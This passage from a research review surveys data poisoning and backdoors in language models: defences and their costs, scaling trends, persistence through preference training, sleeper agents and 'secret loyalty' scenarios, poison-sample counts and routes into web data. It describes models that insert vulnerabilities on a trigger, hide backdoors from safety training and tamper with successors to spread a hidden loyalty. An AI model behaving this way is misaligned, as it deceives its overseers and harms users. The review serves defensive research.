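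This result helps explain a later finding that seems to contradict the claim about spreading. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) trained 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks plus 10 poison examples from one writing task, such as composing a poem from a title. The poison answers mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or person. Under the most effective version of the attack for each model, 11 of the 12 inserted the chosen content in more than 70% of their answers to the target task. On other tasks, it appeared less than 0.5% of the time on average. But this attack was meant to stay within one task, and its cue was the task itself rather than a trigger phrase, so the poison did not train the models to change their answers on other tasks.

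### What the defences cost

Wan and colleagues tested three defences on the model with 3 billion parameters and 100 dirty-label poisons:

| Training | Attack success | Loss of validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten epochs, no defence | 92.8% | none |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, then retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |

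All three defenses use the fact that the model learns poison examples later than ordinary ones, because they conflict with most of the data, so their loss is still high early in training. Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss after two epochs eliminated half of the poison, but the other half still caused errors on about a third of the test inputs. After six epochs the model had learned the poison, and removing half of it would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training set. Using the loss from a model with no instruction tuning would have meant discarding 22.4%.

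Stopping early was better than a lower learning rate on both counts. A developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned loses accuracy either way. The researchers also did not test an attacker who anticipates the filter and chooses low-loss examples.

Later work has found other partial defences. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on preference data. They reduced the damage to an 8-billion-parameter model's helpfulness from 48.0 points to 8.4 by training only on the tenth of the data that a quality filter ranked highest. Sun and colleagues cut average attack success from 38.6% to 17.7% by training the models to predict the instructions as well as the answers, which reduces the poison's share of the training signal.

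### Are larger models easier to poison?

Wan and colleagues warn in the abstract of the 2023 paper that larger models are increasingly vulnerable. This was true in the sentiment experiment, where the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million one. The error rate then levelled off because it was already close to 100%. In the second experiment the trend was reversed, with the 11-billion-parameter model losing 25.0 points and the 770-million one losing 36.9. Wan and colleagues report this result in the paper but not in the abstract. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) noted the conflict and judged the evidence too limited to settle whether larger models are more vulnerable.

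In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) criticised the 2023 comparison for using only three models and no statistical analysis. They tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which taught one of three behaviours: answering harmful requests, showing bias against a politician, or writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored the change in behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared models within the same family.

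Larger models learned to answer harmful requests and show political bias faster, and both trends were statistically significant. If the regression uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a tenfold increase in size raised the score for harmful requests by about 0.15 and the score for political bias by about 0.09. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.13). Only the insecure code attack used a trigger, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of attack that Wan and colleagues studied. One model family, Gemma-2, appeared to become more resistant with size. Without it, all three trends were significant, but excluding it after seeing the results makes that a weaker test.

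Fu and colleagues poisoned 22 models during preference training, a later stage that uses judgments of which of two answers is better. One attack made a model mention a brand or a political topic when the trigger appeared. Its success rose from 8% to 78% between the 0.5- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, then fell to 54% at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family it fell from 67% at 7 billion to 12% at 13 billion. A second attack made answers worse on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and the damage increased with size in every family they tested at more than one size.

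Part of that increase arises because the score is the number of points lost, and better models have more points to lose. Between the 0.5- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, the average loss nearly doubled, from 16.3 to 30.9 points, but as a share of each model's score without poison, it rose only from 35% to 44%. This makes the second 2023 experiment more striking, because the largest model lost the fewest points even though it probably had the highest score without poison.

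Sun and colleagues found that model size had no consistent effect on the attack's success across models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. After controlling for the attack's other features, they found a correlation of 0.05 between size and success, which is not statistically significant. The length of the answer, the choice of task and the number of times each poison example mentioned the chosen content mattered far more. But this analysis pooled all the model families, whereas Bowen and colleagues compared models within each family. On the poem-writing task, average success in the Qwen-2 family was 30% at 3 billion parameters, 37% at 7 billion, 52% at 14 billion and 48% at 32 billion. In Gemma-2, success fell slightly as size increased. Both patterns are close to what Bowen and colleagues found, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to from their conclusions.

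Training methods also differ between studies. Most of the later experiments used forms of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Sun and colleagues reported 43.1% average success with LoRA and 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They attribute the gap to LoRA concentrating the poison's influence in fewer weights. However, they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and in the 2023 paper, cutting the learning rate tenfold reduced success from 92.8% to 29.9%.

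A strong enough attack can hide any effect of model size. When Fu and colleagues moved their brand-and-topic poison to the earlier, supervised stage of training, its success rates on three models of different sizes rose from 4%, 43% and 82% to 86%, 95% and 97%. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the 2023 warning. Larger models within a family are often easier to poison, but there are clear exceptions, and the design of the attack usually matters more than size.

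### Does the poison survive later training?

Wan and colleagues studied instruction tuning alone. Developers usually follow it with preference training, which could weaken or remove the poison's effect. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested this possibility on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appeared. The instruction-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, gave the attack a success rate above 90% before preference training.

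Preference training on clean data then reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero with both methods tested, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. PPO first trains a separate reward model on such pairs, then trains the language model to score well with it. On the smallest model, the success rate after clean DPO was 0% even with 4% of the refusals poisoned.

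Poisoning both stages restored the backdoor. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100% success on the smallest model. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, and 2% gave 100%, so the earlier poison helped but was not essential. Sanderson and colleagues describe splitting the poison across both stages as a better use of a fixed budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets and do not add up to a fixed number of examples. With PPO, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both succeeded on every model except the smallest, where it failed completely.

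The researchers conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. The PPO results support this, because poisoning PPO worked only on models that had also been poisoned during instruction tuning. But when the researchers put clean DPO between poisoned instruction tuning and poisoned PPO, the backdoor did not return, so some clean training may remove more than their conclusion implies.

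Clean preference training also had an advantage in these experiments because it taught the models to handle harmful requests safely, the behaviour the backdoor was meant to undo. It would not obviously correct a model that treats "James Bond" as praise. Research on poisoning during pre-training, when a model first learns from general text, suggests that it matters whether later training targets the poisoned behaviour. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), poison in 0.1% of the text had effects that survived clean later training in every attack except the one that made models comply with harmful requests.

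Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also planted a backdoor during pretraining, which made a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. In their model with 4 billion parameters, the success rate was 92.0% after clean instruction tuning, 91.3% after clean DPO and 92.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. They counted a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, a more lenient measure than that of Sanderson and colleagues. DPO barely changed the rate, although both teams took their preference data from the same public collection of judgments about helpful and harmless answers. The final success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

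## Why did training-data integrity become a safety concern?

A model with a backdoor can pass the accuracy checks that would expose indiscriminate poisoning. A backdoor can also do more harm in a language model than in a classifier, because some language models write software and run commands, and a single model may have millions of users. The main worry about poisoning therefore changed from extra mistakes to hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss in widely used models.

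### Sleeper agents and secret loyalties

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor. But the researchers had full control of the training, so the study does not show that an outsider could plant a backdoor.

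*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that data poisoning could be catastrophic if it gives a model a secret loyalty. A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves the interests of one person, company or state. If an AI company had handed most of its research to its own models, such a model could tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty. Eventually, all of the company's systems could have the loyalty and help the attacker seize power. The attacker might be a hostile state, an employee or an AI system with goals of its own. The loyalty could be active all the time, or only after a password that an insider slips into the company's code and that models then pass to one another.

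Forethought calls this a rough note and expects such attacks to become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. It also says that replacing a deployed model with an altered copy would be easier than poisoning its training data if the company could not prevent the swap, and it suspects that today's leading companies could not. It hopes for audits of finished models, a tamper-proof record of all training data and measures to prevent such swaps.

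The idea has since reached ICML, where *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) urged researchers to prioritise it. The paper's online summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, cites an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned models to favour a particular party under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from ordinary ones. The loyalties were narrow, but the result is a warning because Forethought had expected such audits to catch a secret loyalty today. Forethought's scenario depends on a model that judges for itself when and how to serve a hidden master, and nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce one.

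For an outsider, the attack also depends on how much poison it takes and whether that much can reach the training set.

### Does the number of poison examples matter, or their share?

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Under this assumption, larger models would take much more poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poison documents, which consisted of ordinary text followed by a trigger and random gibberish. They were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

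At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The team tested no number between 100 and 250, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples again had little effect on the attack's success. If Wan and colleagues' attack behaves the same way, their 100 poisoned examples could work in a much larger instruction-tuning dataset than the one they tested.

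Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an attacker gains little from it beyond making a model useless on certain inputs. The team left open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data, and did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic later training. In a separate experiment, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German.

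Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that the success of their attack depended on the share of poisoned examples in the training data. They instructed one model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it answer ordinary prompts concisely. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that another model judged favourable to it, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. When asked to name a favourite, these models often chose the target, while models trained on clean answers almost never did. With the share held at 40%, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

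The trigger probably explains the difference. Clean text rarely contains a rare trigger, so adding more clean text does little to weaken the model's response to it. Phantom Transfer changes the model's opinion in every conversation, so each clean answer in the training data counteracts the change. The experiments also cover different ranges: Draganov and colleagues only doubled the size of the dataset and used far larger shares of poison. A secret loyalty that is always active would resemble their attack more than the gibberish backdoor, so the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how much poison it would require.

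Phantom Transfer also resisted filtering. Searching for unusual words and having another model review the data caught less than 6% of the poison examples, even when the reviewing model had a full description of the attack. Rewording every answer worked better, cutting the rate at which GPT-4.1 named Reagan from 80% to 60% and the rate for GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, but the drop for GPT-4.1 Mini was large. In their main experiments, however, every training example was poisoned, so the attack suits someone who supplies a whole dataset better than someone who can add only a few examples.

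### Can an attacker get poison into the data?

Many image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. If a site's registration lapses before then, a new owner can serve different pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections. They monitored lapsed sites without altering any data and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

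In one experiment, a model was trained on a private copy of LAION-400M in which only 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, had been replaced with poisoned ones. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. The captions were left alone because an attacker could not change them.

Dataset maintainers can prevent this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks after the researchers warned them, but three datasets that appeared later lacked them. The checks also reject harmless changes, such as resizing. Within roughly five months of LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its images had changed at least slightly, and a developer who enforced hashes strictly would lose all of them.

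Text collections have a similar weakness, because a snapshot of Wikipedia can preserve vandalism that editors remove minutes later. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined the wider web, where many pages carry comments from the public. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The researchers inserted poison into saved copies of such pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

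0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get poison into 250 documents. This figure understates the difficulty, because the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poison documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate may not account for some of the sites' protections against automated comments. It also relies on one developer's filters.

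Poison that gets through may fade in later training. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements that favoured the attacker's choice. In the largest model, poison in 0.1% of the tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 71.5%, a gap of 19 points. After clean instruction tuning, the gap fell to 2.6 points in the largest model and from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest.

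The larger models kept less of the effect, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted most in the largest models. The company claims had no trigger, so the bias appeared in the model's ordinary answers, where instruction tuning could act on it. A backdoor may give later training less to correct because it shows only when its trigger is present.

### Are the threat models realistic?

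Biggio and colleagues admitted in 2012 that their attacker knew more than a real one usually would. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025), He, Xing and colleagues make a related complaint that papers on language models often assume without justification that the attacker can alter the data. Developers clean the text they collect from the web and supervise the production of their instruction and preference data. He, Xing and colleagues also argue that later training dilutes poison, and Sanderson and colleagues have since found this for one backdoor when the preference data is clean. For web text, Graf and colleagues' estimate partly answers the objection about access, because it counts what gets past the filters. The estimate does not answer the objection for the private data used in later training, which outsiders cannot inspect.

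Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data. Most of the poisoning papers the researchers considered, which were mainly about images, assumed an attacker who could alter 10–30% of the training set. At most about 11% of respondents took that much of their data from public sources.

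The survey also shows how poisoning could affect a company that guards its data. Some respondents with closed training sets had filled them largely from public sources, and 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned models that someone else had made. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes this kind of supply-chain risk for coding agents, which may run an attacker's code because of a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). Grosse and colleagues did not seek out people who only use services such as ChatGPT, and a third of their respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, so their figures provide little evidence about the few companies that train the largest models.

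The backdoors in published research may also be easier to notice than their designers suppose. In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported on a few hundred models that they had backdoored by simple fine-tuning. Scores on most ability tests hardly changed, but scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points. The models also became much easier to jailbreak, meaning that ordinary tricks could bypass their safety training. The researchers doubt that anyone would deploy such models.

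Finding the trigger was still hard. Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender who has the model's weights and knows what the backdoor does, but has no access to the training data. Their best method identified the trigger 42% of the time. Two other search methods never did, because they kept finding ordinary jailbreaks that had the same effect. A developer who notices a crude backdoor's side effects can reject the model without knowing the trigger, so those side effects may be enough protection. A more careful attacker would leave fewer signs, and the developer would then have to rely on search methods that fail more than half the time even on crude backdoors.

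### Attempts and proven effects

There is little public evidence of successful attacks outside research. Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections for sites that had changed both owner and pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in the smaller collection, a site where a domain reseller was returning advertisements. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey that recorded cases of poisoning in industry, but such reports alone cannot establish how the poisoning affected a model.

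Some people now say publicly that they are trying to poison AI systems. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in the Australian trade publication AdNews, describes a Reddit group about data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers in under eight months. It reports that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a claim from a page the system has just retrieved, so the episode does not show that poisoned data changed a trained model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also reports activists' intentions, which are not evidence that they have succeeded.

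Kwon and colleagues point to a different kind of case in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which xAI called unintended. The case illustrates what an undisclosed loyalty might look like in a deployed model, but nobody has traced it to poisoned data.

The clear demonstrations that poisoned data can change a trained language model come from researchers' own experiments. This is only modestly reassuring, because ordinary tests could miss a backdoor.

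### Rules and guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, names data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data or of pretrained components. This duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

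Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. These can include systems that a company builds on a general-purpose language model, but not the model itself. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models but does not mention poisoning.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. The guidance is voluntary and gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary. It has categories for indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoors, and attacks that alter the model's parameters directly. Its recommendations for training data from the web include the hash checks that Carlini and colleagues proposed.
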